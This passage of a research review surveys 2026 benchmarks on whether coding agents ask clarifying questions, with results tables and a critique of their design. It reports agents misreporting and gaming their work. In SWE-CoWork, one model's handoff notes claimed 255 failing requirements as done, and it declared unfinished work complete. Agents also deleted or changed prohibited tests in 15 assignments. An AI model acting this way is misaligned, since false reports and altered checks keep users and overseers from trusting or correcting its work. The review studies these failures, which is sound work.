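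The GPT models tended to act confidently on false beliefs. Such beliefs accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures on the queries when the models couldn't ask questions, and the share changed little when they could. In one task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. In another, it wrote a query that used a column called `economic_resilience`, even though the database had no such column according to the business notes.

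Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often did not take the decisive step. On the queries, it was the only model to state outright that a task was infeasible. "Alignment" failures are those in which an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When Claude could ask questions, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 40% of these failures, compared with 35% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 31% for Gemini. Claude's figure comes from 20 runs, so there is little evidence that it was unusual in this respect. The most quoted figure, 45%, comes from another 20 runs in which Claude had no way of asking.

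Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when it could ask questions. Without the tool for asking questions, 28 of its 50 tool-use failures on the queries came from never making the essential call. With it, only 3 of 17 did, and most of the rest came from making the call with wrong details. *HiL-Bench*, a summary for a general audience (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), describes Gemini's questions as usually too broad to obtain the missing information.

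These patterns were clearest on the queries. On the software tasks, the models failed in more similar ways, and none stated that a task was infeasible. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that each pattern is a stable property of the model. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know general engineering practice so well that they fill gaps in software tasks with plausible defaults, whereas an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap.

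### The same models in Codex and Claude Code

Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, pass@3 was 7% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 3% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. In SWE-agent, the same models scored 29% and 27% on the whole benchmark. One likely reason is that the SWE-agent prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find an answer in the environment. Some of the commercial tools discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code.

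The team then added instructions and the `ask_human` tool. Telling Codex that it must ask, and would fail otherwise, raised the average number of questions it asked from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass@3 from 7% to 53%. Similar instructions had much less effect on Claude Code, which asked only 0.9 more questions on average and reached a pass@3 of 12%. It responded better to a rule that answers implied by existing code were "not good enough", but its best score was only 15%.

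The strict rule helps on HiL-Bench because the code never contains the information needed to resolve a blocker. In the billing application, the same rule would make the agent ask which file format to use, even though three existing exports show the format.

### Newer models

Models have improved quickly since the benchmark appeared. The table compares the scores in the paper with the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues link to the benchmark, as it stood on 5 December 2026:

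| Model | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | 4.3 |

The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but the last two rows suggest that they are pass@3 over both kinds of task. Four older models now score 11 to 15 points higher than in the paper, with no explanation given. Something in the tasks, the answering tool or the runs must have changed, so comparing 24% in April with 80% now would overstate the progress. Within the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

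The paper's conclusion that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance is out of date. Under the assumptions of the four-blocker calculation, a pass@3 of 80% corresponds to a recall of about 80%, so the best model may still miss about one blocker in five. Some of the improvement could come from training on the benchmark's 200 public tasks or on similar ones. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help show how much.

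### A benchmark in which asking is always right

Trinh and colleagues selected their tasks so that guessing fails. A pass is therefore good evidence that the agent asked, but the selection excludes every case where a sensible assumption would have been enough. An agent that chose a reasonable default, stated it clearly and made it easy to change would fail HiL-Bench, although many users would be happy with its work.

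None of HiL-Bench's 300 tasks is fully specified, whereas Ambig-SWE mixed complete issues with incomplete ones. Needless questions lower an agent's precision, but the benchmark can't test whether the agent would refrain from asking when a request is complete. An agent could learn that every task has three to five gaps and keep looking until it had found that many, which would work well on this benchmark but annoy users whose requests have fewer gaps.

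The answering tool treats any question outside the registry as irrelevant. SWE-bench Pro tasks can contain gaps that nobody planted, and an agent that asks about one gets no answer and loses precision. Claude's low precision on software may partly reflect such questions, though Trinh and colleagues don't report how many there were. The tool also gives information about at most one blocker per question. If an agent asks about the meaning of "overdue" and the collection minimum in one question, it gets only one answer, whereas the owner of the billing application would probably give both.

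In other ways the tool is more helpful than a person, as the simulated user in Ambig-SWE was. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) compared people with a simulated user on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. After an agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of the people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. Real users might therefore leave some blockers unresolved even when the agent asks a good question.

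Zhou's benchmark also contains facts that sound important but don't change the best plan. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly more likely to uncover a fact if it mattered. HiL-Bench has no such irrelevant facts, and its precision score counts a question about a harmless detail the same as one about a real gap that the annotators overlooked.

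### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to ask better questions through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. They chose Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a run, so they split it into rewards that give the model more frequent feedback:

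- Each question that targets a blocker earns 0.3.
- Each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker costs 0.1.
- At the end, the model earns the share of blockers that it found.

If a task has four blockers and the model asks five questions, three of which each find a new blocker, it earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4, or 1.45. If it asks 50 questions to find all four, it earns 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 1, or −2.4. The penalty for repetition closes the loophole in Ask-F1. Correct code earns no reward, so any rise in the pass rate must be indirect.

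The final reward is zero if the model finds no blockers. Trinh and colleagues describe this condition as a gate against never asking, but it changes nothing because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. A run with no questions scores zero in total, which is more than a run where none of the questions finds a blocker.

The reward also encourages speculative questions. With four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. A model that always asked at that threshold would need six or seven questions for each blocker it found, more than most users would tolerate. A larger penalty for misses would make the model more selective.

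The team trained separate versions on 120 query tasks and 120 software tasks and tested them on the remaining 30 of each kind:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, queries | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Pass@3, queries | 11% | – | 24% |
| Pass@3, software | 1% | – | 7% |

After training on queries, the model's Ask-F1 on queries was slightly higher than the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the main experiment. On software, it remained below all four larger models. The gains in pass rate are small, about four of the 30 query tasks and two of the 30 software tasks, so the software gain could easily be chance.

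Nearly half of the improvement in Ask-F1 carried over to the other kind of task. Trinh and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But a model that had learned a simpler habit, asking several specific questions every time, would also improve on both kinds of task, because both have the same question tool, the same grading and three to five blockers.

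*Asking What Matters* avoids part of this difficulty by rewarding qualities of the questions themselves. After training, 26% of its model's questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. But that model only has to write questions about a task, while an agent in HiL-Bench also has to decide when to interrupt its work. Trinh and colleagues could test whether training improved that decision by running the trained model on the original, complete tasks and counting how often it still asks questions.

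## SWE-Clar and SWE-CoWork: requirements held by clients and colleagues

HiL-Bench counts a blocker as resolved once the agent has received the answer. But the agent can still misunderstand the answer, or understand it and write code that doesn't follow it. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 track requirements from the person who knows them to the finished software. In *SWE-Clar*, released in October, the agent is a freelancer with one client. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs.

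### One interview and two separate runs

The *SWE-Clar* team, from two universities and the online freelancing marketplace Upwork, found 122 long Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 in total. They kept the 100 that they could reproduce on a local machine and grade with tests. All are commissions for new software, though the agent's workspace contains some starter code. GPT-6 Astra extracted 512 requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per task, from the original requests and the conversations that followed between client and freelancer. Each requirement has its own question, reference answer and hidden tests.

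The agent receives an incomplete request and interviews a simulated client who has the complete requirements. It can ask any number of questions, but the client answers only the questions asked. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. The agent therefore has to work out what might be missing.

A supervisor model checks each of the simulated client's replies before the agent sees it, and it rejected 561 of 4,418. About 300 of the rejected drafts contained an error, as did about 58 of the replies that replaced them. Without this check, at least 7% of the client's answers would have been wrong. In studies that use a simulated user without a supervisor, some of the failures attributed to agents may be due to the user's mistakes.

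When the agent ends the interview, the researchers save the request, the conversation and whatever the agent found in the workspace, then start two runs from that point. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes the task only if the software passes every test. In the other, the agent answers the requirement questions. It can read the files but not change or run anything, and a judge model gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

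The agent answers questions and writes code in separate runs because a question can reveal the requirement it asks about. Suppose the owner of the billing application has a collection minimum but leaves it out of the request, and the agent never asks about it. From the question "Which overdue invoices does the export leave out?", the agent would learn that some invoices have to stay out. If it then wrote the code in the same run, it might look for a threshold it would otherwise have missed. If the questions came after the coding instead, the agent could by then have worked out details it didn't know when the interview ended.

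### Scores by model

| Model | Tasks passed | Requirements that passed their tests | Score on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
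| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, each model's pass rate has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

The pass rate is much higher for requirements than for tasks because one failed requirement fails the whole task. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 88.5% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would pass 0.885⁵, or 54%, of the tasks. It passed 67%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. We would expect this if one missed question or bad design decision tends to make several requirements fail.

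Across the nine models, those that did better on the questions also passed more tasks (correlation 0.89). A stronger model is likely to be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that better interviews produce better software. To find out what the interviews contributed, the researchers had to vary how much information the same model had.

### What the client's answers were worth

The two cheapest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, each attempted all 100 tasks under three conditions: without a client, with the usual interview, and with the complete requirements from the start.

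| Model and measure | No client | Interview | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: score on the questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: score on the questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

To summarise the benefit, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between no client and complete requirements the interview closed:

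gap closed = (interview − no client) ÷ (complete requirements − no client)

For Luna, this is (49 − 6) ÷ (75 − 6) = 43 ÷ 69, or 62.3%. For Flash, it is (39 − 5) ÷ (71 − 5) = 34 ÷ 66, or 51.5%.

The ratio leaves out the tasks that a model fails even with the complete requirements. Luna passed 6 tasks without a client, and the interview added 43. Complete requirements would have added another 26, and the other 25 failed regardless. So incomplete interviews caused about as many failures as Luna's limits as a programmer. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system in *Ask or Assume?* closed 94% of a gap of only 15.6 points, so Luna's 62.3% is a much larger gain.

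Luna passed 75 tasks when given complete requirements, while GPT-6 Astra passed 67 after conducting its own interviews. Luna cost about 10 cents a task and Astra about $5.39. The difference in tasks passed is within the margin of error, but it suggests that a good specification can help as much as a much better model. The researchers gave complete requirements only to the two cheap models, so it is unknown how much Astra would improve with them.

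Part of the gain comes from details that few real clients could supply. The tests have to start the software in a particular way, send inputs in a set format and check for specific outputs and error codes. An agent without a client is unlikely to guess all of these, which helps explain why it passes only 5% or 6% of the tasks. The 2026 audits of SWE-bench criticized tests that require unstated names like these. *SWE-Clar* is fairer because the agent can ask for them, and its instructions tell it to check how the software will be called and what its inputs and outputs are. But the simulated client knows every field name and error code, whereas a small business owner would probably know the refund policy but not the error code for a rejected refund. The results don't separate business rules from these technical details, so interviewing a non-technical client could add much less than 43 points.

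The instructions also tell the agents to ask about missing decisions before they finish the interview, so the scores measure how well an agent asks, not whether it would ask without being told to. Several of the models in Ambig-SWE rarely asked without a firm prompt.

### Obtaining, understanding and implementing a requirement

The agents stopped early, even though the client was patient and they could ask as much as they wanted. When an agent ended the interview, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. These averages leave out unusually short and long conversations. The agents often knew more than this, because the client had partly disclosed some requirements and the agents could infer others from the workspace. They could therefore still score 72% to 88% on the questions.

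The agents usually understood a requirement once the client had disclosed it in full. In the 1,962 such cases across the nine models, the agents later explained the requirement correctly about 90% of the time, incompletely 6% of the time and wrongly 4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Luna gave wrong explanations at similar rates (3.2% and 3.0%), but Luna gave incomplete ones more often (14.9%, compared with 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra).

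Under its instructions, the judge looks for mistakes such as wrong boundaries, defaults and error cases. Suppose the owner of the billing application said to leave out invoices *below* 50 euros, and the agent then excluded invoices of 50 euros *or less*. The agent would wrongly exclude an invoice for exactly 50 euros, even though it had asked the right question and got a clear answer. A benchmark that counts answered questions would still give it full credit.

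Far more often, an agent could explain a requirement correctly but its software failed the test. The table divides each model's failed requirements by how well the model had explained them:

| Model | Failed requirements, out of 512 | Explained correctly | Explained in part | Explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 39 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 35 | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 31 | 44 | 18 |
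| GLM-5.3 Flash | 119 | 40 | 43 | 36 |

About two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on requirements it could explain correctly, compared with about one-third of Luna's and Flash's. The better models mainly have fewer failures of the other two kinds. Better questions can therefore prevent only a minority of the remaining failures for an agent like Astra.

In one of Luna's tasks, for example, the software had to reject badly formed historical data with an error but return empty results for a valid empty history. Luna's explanation of this rule was correct, but its code first converted any input into a list. This turned an empty dictionary, which is invalid, into an empty list, which is valid, so the software returned empty results instead of an error. A test for that case would have exposed the mistake.

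However, the explanation and the code come from separate runs, and a model could interpret the same conversation differently in each. It could explain a rule correctly but misread it when writing the code, so some of the failures in the "explained correctly" column may be misunderstandings. Repeating both runs several times from the same interview would show how many.

Software can also pass the test for a requirement that the agent left out of its explanation or explained wrongly. In another of Luna's tasks, a filter had to return an empty result when nothing matched. Luna left this case out of its explanation but handled it correctly in the code. GPT-6 Astra gave wrong explanations for 19 requirements, and its software passed the tests for 13 of them. An agent may work out the right behaviour while coding, or the default behaviour may happen to be right.

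### A company in which nobody has the full list

A single client who knows every requirement is a convenient simplification. In a company, the finance department might know the collection minimum and the developer of the mailer might know about the 14 days, while an old document still gives a figure that nobody uses anymore.

Xuan reproduces this situation with 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, covering 11 programming languages. Each starts with a handoff text that averages a little over 200 words, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*. The agent also gets a project board, chat logs, documents in several versions and old code changes. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra plays the 26 colleagues, and on average about six of them hold the requirements for an assignment. The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, write and test the code,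 and leave a handoff note.

Some of the documents describe designs that the company has rejected, and others contradict the chat logs (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*). A colleague may know only part of the answer, send the agent to somebody else or put off replying, whereas Ambig-SWE's simulated user did none of this deliberately.

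Xuan tested eleven models, and only two completed more than one assignment:

| Model | Tests of new behaviour passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

In *SWE-CoWork*, an agent can finish an assignment without speaking to anyone. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, and obtained just under 2% of the requirements they held. So some of the differences between models reflect whether they ask, which *SWE-Clar* largely assumes they will.

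GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving also attempted the assignments with the complete requirements from the start. The share of tests each passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but neither completed any more assignments. So few assignments were completed that a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there was no gain comparable to the 26 extra tasks that Luna passed in *SWE-Clar* when it had the complete requirements.

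The size of the work probably accounts for much of the difference. The reference solutions in SWE-CoWork add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, and an agent completes an assignment only if it meets every requirement without breaking anything that already works. As with the blockers in HiL-Bench, the chances multiply. With ten independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 63% of the time completes 1% of assignments, and at 79% it completes 9%. To complete half, it would need to meet each requirement 93% of the time. This is only an illustration, because tests don't correspond neatly to requirements and failures aren't independent, but it shows why a 16-point gain in tests passed can leave the number of completed assignments almost unchanged.

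### Where Claude Opus 5.5 lost requirements

Xuan traced individual requirements through the runs of Claude Opus 5.5. For the topics it asked about, the model sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

One reason is that the model didn't always follow up. Colleagues put off answering 450 times, and in 153 of those cases the model never returned to the question, Cornelißen reports. It often had hours of the working day left to do so, according to Antipov. Most earlier benchmarks couldn't detect this fault, because their simulated users answer at once. An agent that asks a good question at the right time, is told "I'll check and let you know", and then guesses does no better than one that never asked.

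Losses during implementation were at least as large. Of the failed tests that the analysis could link to a requirement, 56% failed in the implementation even though the model knew the requirement. This is fairly close to the figure for Claude Opus 5 in *SWE-Clar*, where 35 of 69 failures concerned requirements that the model could explain. However, the two studies measure knowledge differently. *SWE-Clar* tests whether the agent can state the requirement, while Xuan traces whether the agent acquired it, so the 56% could include requirements that Opus 5.5 obtained but misunderstood.

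In 49 runs, the model also stopped before finishing the assigned work. In one project, it declared the work complete although its own notes listed eight unresolved items. Asking more questions or understanding the answers better would not have helped there, because the model already had a list of the remaining work.

The model's handoff notes were also unreliable. Across all its assignments, it reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. This matters for any approach that lets an agent guess and report its assumptions afterwards. If the invoice agent writes "invoices below the minimum are excluded" and the code doesn't exclude them, the owner has no reason to check, so the note is more misleading than if it had left the requirement out.

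Some failures came from violating stated instructions rather than from missing information. Agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests.

Cornelißen notes several limits to this analysis. It covers only one model, another model (GPT-6 Astra) classified the behaviour, and the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory. Nobody has compared the simulated colleagues with real ones. Real colleagues might remind an agent that they still owe it an answer, or interrupt when they notice it building the wrong thing.

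### Users who stay involved

In *SWE-Clar*, the client is unavailable once coding starts, so any wrong assumption stays in the finished software. The original Upwork conversations partly support this design. Among jobs where the client revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The remaining 31% came later, when a real freelancer may already have been working. Two benchmarks from June 2026 keep the user involved throughout.

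In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with a vague request, then reveals the requirements step by step, inspecting the agent's files and criticising what is wrong, until the agent has heard the whole goal. The tasks and tests come from existing benchmarks, so the researchers can measure how much harder the same task becomes when the requirements arrive in conversation. Agents recovered most of what the user wanted, and few of the remaining failures were due only to missing information. The agents introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code as the feedback accumulated.

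*SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds tasks from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. Its simulated user follows the original user's intentions and steps in only under conditions taken from the recording, such as when the new agent makes a similar mistake. The researchers check the final code and also measure how much correction the agent needed. Two agents might both deliver an export that uses the 14-day rule, one because it asked and the other because the user noticed the wrong invoices and complained. Their final code would be the same, but only the second agent would have needed correction.

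An agent's silent guess does less damage when a user is watching and can see the mistake. A user would easily spot an export full of invoices that are two days late, but would have trouble noticing that a check for badly formed data is missing. Staying in contact also doesn't help every agent. In *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash, like Luna, did worse when it could also ask while coding, passing 13% of the tasks instead of 39%. Its score on the requirement questions fell from 73% to 51%. The researchers suspect that agents confuse abandoned assumptions with current requirements, and suggest that an agent should update its list of requirements, its plan and its tests whenever an answer changes something.

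## Real developer requests and the questions deployed agents ask

Researchers wrote or edited the requests in all of these benchmarks. In 2026, several teams instead studied what developers type when they use coding agents for their own work. Those requests contain far less information than benchmark statements, but the missing information reduces agents' performance less than we would expect from results on the shortened issues in Ambig-SWE.

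### What developers leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 real requests with 1,229 task statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The real requests come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of about 6,000 sessions with Claude Code, Cursor and other agents. Kim and colleagues took the first message of each session and kept those that asked for a bug fix or new code. GPT-5.4 then sorted the content into six kinds of information:

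| Kind of information | What it tells the agent | Real requests | Benchmark statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | What goes wrong, or which feature to add | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour (bugs only) | What the program should do instead | 5% | 74% |
| Reproduction steps (bugs only) | How to make the error appear | 9% | 67% |
| Environment (bugs only) | Versions and operating system | 3% | 26% |
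| Motivation (features only) | Why the user wants the feature | 9% | 96% |
| Additional information | Links, dates, names and the like | 27–30% | 48–53% |

In 88% of real requests, the developer gave a problem statement and at most some additional information, compared with 7% of benchmark statements.

A request with little detail can still be clear. One of the shortened benchmark issues reads "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command", and an agent can see how the option should work from other Django commands that have it. Another, from the plotting library Matplotlib, is a request to fix a selection tool that forces the axes to include zero. It doesn't state the desired behaviour, but the tool should obviously stop doing this.

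Bare requests aren't always short. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured. A problem statement can include a pasted error message, and a few very long messages may have raised the average.

The 88% also depends on which requests Kim and colleagues removed. They discarded 871 of 1,589 candidates, mostly because a person hadn't written them. Of these, 523 were plans from Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent studies a task and proposes a plan before it edits anything. Excluding the plans makes sense in a study of how people write, but an agent that starts from one has much more information, and the user may have settled several questions while approving it. If all 523 plans were detailed, including them would lower the share of bare requests to about half.

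### Which omissions hurt

Kim and colleagues built 381 task families from the two benchmarks, 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests, to measure the effect of the missing information. They used only issues that contained every kind of information for their type, though the team added environment details to some bug reports. GPT-5.4 divided each issue into its parts and rewrote them in the casual, imperative style of real requests. The team could then give an agent any combination of parts and grade its code with the same hidden tests.

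The main comparison presented each task in its original form and as a bare, realistic request. Seven models attempted each version three times and had nobody to answer questions. On average, they resolved 46.8% of the original tasks and 40.4% of the bare requests, a loss of 6.4 percentage points. Every model lost between 4 and 8 points. The loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7).

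The casual wording was not to blame. When Kim and colleagues changed the style but kept all the information, the average result for four models stayed the same on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on feature requests, and no model's change was statistically significant. They then removed one kind of information at a time:

| Task type | Removed | Average change in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Additional information, environment and reproduction steps | −1.8 points |
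| Bug fix | Desired behaviour as well | a further −8.0 points |
| Feature request | Motivation | −3.4 points |

Removing the desired behaviour caused a significant loss for all four models. The evidence on motivation is weaker, because removing it caused a significant loss only for DeepSeek V4 Flash (7.1 points). The other models lost 2 to 3 points.

These results make sense given what an agent can find out alone. Suppose the owner of the billing application reports, "The export lists an invoice that is five days late. Fix it." The agent can check which version of the language is installed and run the export to reproduce the problem. But it can't tell whether the export should wait 14 days, 30 days or until someone has sent a reminder. For a new export, the motivation could settle a similar question. If the owner explains that the list is for a collection agency, the agent has a reason to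 leave out invoices that became overdue yesterday. LHAW found much the same on coding tasks, where a missing goal did more harm than a missing input.

But the 8-point loss probably overstates what real users lose. SWE-bench Pro supplements each issue with a list of requirements describing the behaviour its hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the statement before splitting it into parts, so for bug fixes much of it probably ended up under "desired behaviour". Removing that part would then also remove details needed only to pass the tests. For feature requests, the list may have stayed in the problem statement. If so, some of the "bare" feature requests still contained most of the specification, which would help explain their smaller loss.

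In the *Ask or Assume?* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 16 points lower when the issues were shortened, more than twice the average drop here. The models and scaffolds differ, and so does the way the issues were shortened. GPT-4o's summaries drop most of the specific names in an issue, whereas the real-style requests keep the code, file paths and error messages in the parts that remain.

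A bare request is therefore a poor signal that the agent should ask. If an agent asked about every one of these tasks and always got the missing information, it would succeed on about six more per hundred. The agent needs to recognise the few requests where it can't infer the desired behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools ask about desired behaviour or motivation before starting, or that the agent infer them and write them into the task. Inferring them helps only if the agent is right, and the user can correct a wrong inference only if the agent shows it to them.

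Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Those models might infer more from the code, or might have memorized more of the original issues, which are public.

### Requests that change during a session

RealSWE uses only the first message, but many developers add to their request later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that an earlier study, *Programming by Chat* (2026), looked at 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go.

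In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov of JetBrains measured how requests change within a session, using 4,782 sessions with the coding agent in the company's code editors. The first message averaged about 31 words, and later ones averaged 16 to 19. About half of the sessions (50.9%) contained only one user message, a third contained at least three, and a tenth contained eight or more.

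A language model assigned each of the roughly 14,000 messages to one of 16 types. Bug fixes (25.9%) and new features (18.9%) made up less than half of the messages, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In the rest, developers asked how the code worked, planned a change, requested a review or told the agent to run something. They often switched between types of request within a session. A developer might ask for a feature, then ask about existing behaviour, then discuss a plan.

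These labels are approximate. Three classifier models agreed with each other on 76% of messages on average, and the team had no human labels to check their labels against. The two studies also disagree about SWE-bench Pro. Slinko and colleagues classify 39% of its tasks as bug fixes, while Kim and colleagues classify 57%. Whether something is a bug or a missing feature is often a matter of opinion, but RealSWE's advice depends on the distinction, because desired behaviour matters for one and motivation for the other.

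In a one-shot test, the agent receives a complete specification and submits its work once, so the test can't measure whether the agent keeps track of requirements that arrive over several messages. In a first attempt to measure this, Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages each, without adding or removing any requirement. Four models attempted both versions. Costs roughly doubled with the three-message version, but resolve rates showed no consistent change. With three runs per condition and no significance tests, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

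This result is more encouraging than the PwC study, in which some late answers helped much less than early ones. But Slinko and colleagues required each message to make sense on its own and to build on the state of the code after the previous one. An agent that followed the messages in order never had to guess a detail that a later message would contradict. The messages were also fixed in advance, so the user couldn't answer a question or object to a mistake. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a developer writes "export the overdue invoices" and adds, after seeing the file, that the rule for "overdue" was 14 days.

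Slinko and colleagues also scored how closely a benchmark resembles real sessions in length, message types and the order of those types. The original SWE-bench Pro scores 0 out of 100, but only because it has one message per task and they compared it with sessions of at least three. Splitting the tasks raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the repository raises it to 77.8. They mainly argue that no single pattern is realistic for everyone. For example, developers in the SWE-chat sessions planned more and asked the agent to run things more often than JetBrains users did. The 88% figure could also differ between products.

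So a developer who sends a short first message may intend to supply the rest later, may not have thought of it, or may want the agent to decide. *SWE-chat* has a category for "vague requesters", who underspecify a task and leave the decisions to the agent. Its most common type of user, though, is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. The nitpicker will probably catch a wrong guess about "overdue", but the vague requester may not check. With a vague requester, the agent may do better to state its assumption than to ask a question, since the requester wanted to avoid making the decision.

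The half of JetBrains sessions with only one message are harder to interpret. Some of these developers surely got what they wanted at once. Others may have given up, corrected the code by hand or failed to notice a mistake, and a count of messages can't distinguish these cases.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Changing a benchmark's prompt can make agents ask more or less, so benchmarks don't show how often agents interrupt people in ordinary use. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect users' privacy, Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers worked with the grouped results instead of reading the conversations.

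In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude estimated the complexity of each user's goal and identified where the agent asked for clarification and where the user interrupted it. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. For scale, new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

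Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks usually take longer and involve more decisions, so an agent has more opportunities to ask. If a complex task involves ten times as many decisions as a simple one and the agent asks only twice as often, it is asking about a smaller share of the decisions.

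Claude also grouped the agent's reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

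Only about one stop in eight was explicitly about a vague or incomplete request. Some of the choices between approaches must also concern ambiguity, such as "Should the export use the dashboard's rule or the mailer's?", but that category would also include a choice between two equally good software libraries. The agent would need to ask for passwords or approval even if the task statement were perfect. The total number of stops is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent notices gaps in a request.

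Users most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. The agent probably should have asked first in some of the 32%, but others may have been ordinary programming mistakes, and the published categories don't separate the two.

The most important limitation is that these figures count only the times the agent stopped, so they miss its silent guesses. In the terms used for Ambig-SWE, they measure how often the agent asked, but not how many of its questions were needless or how many gaps it missed. Measuring those would require checking a sample of tasks against what the users wanted, which Anthropic's privacy rules make difficult.

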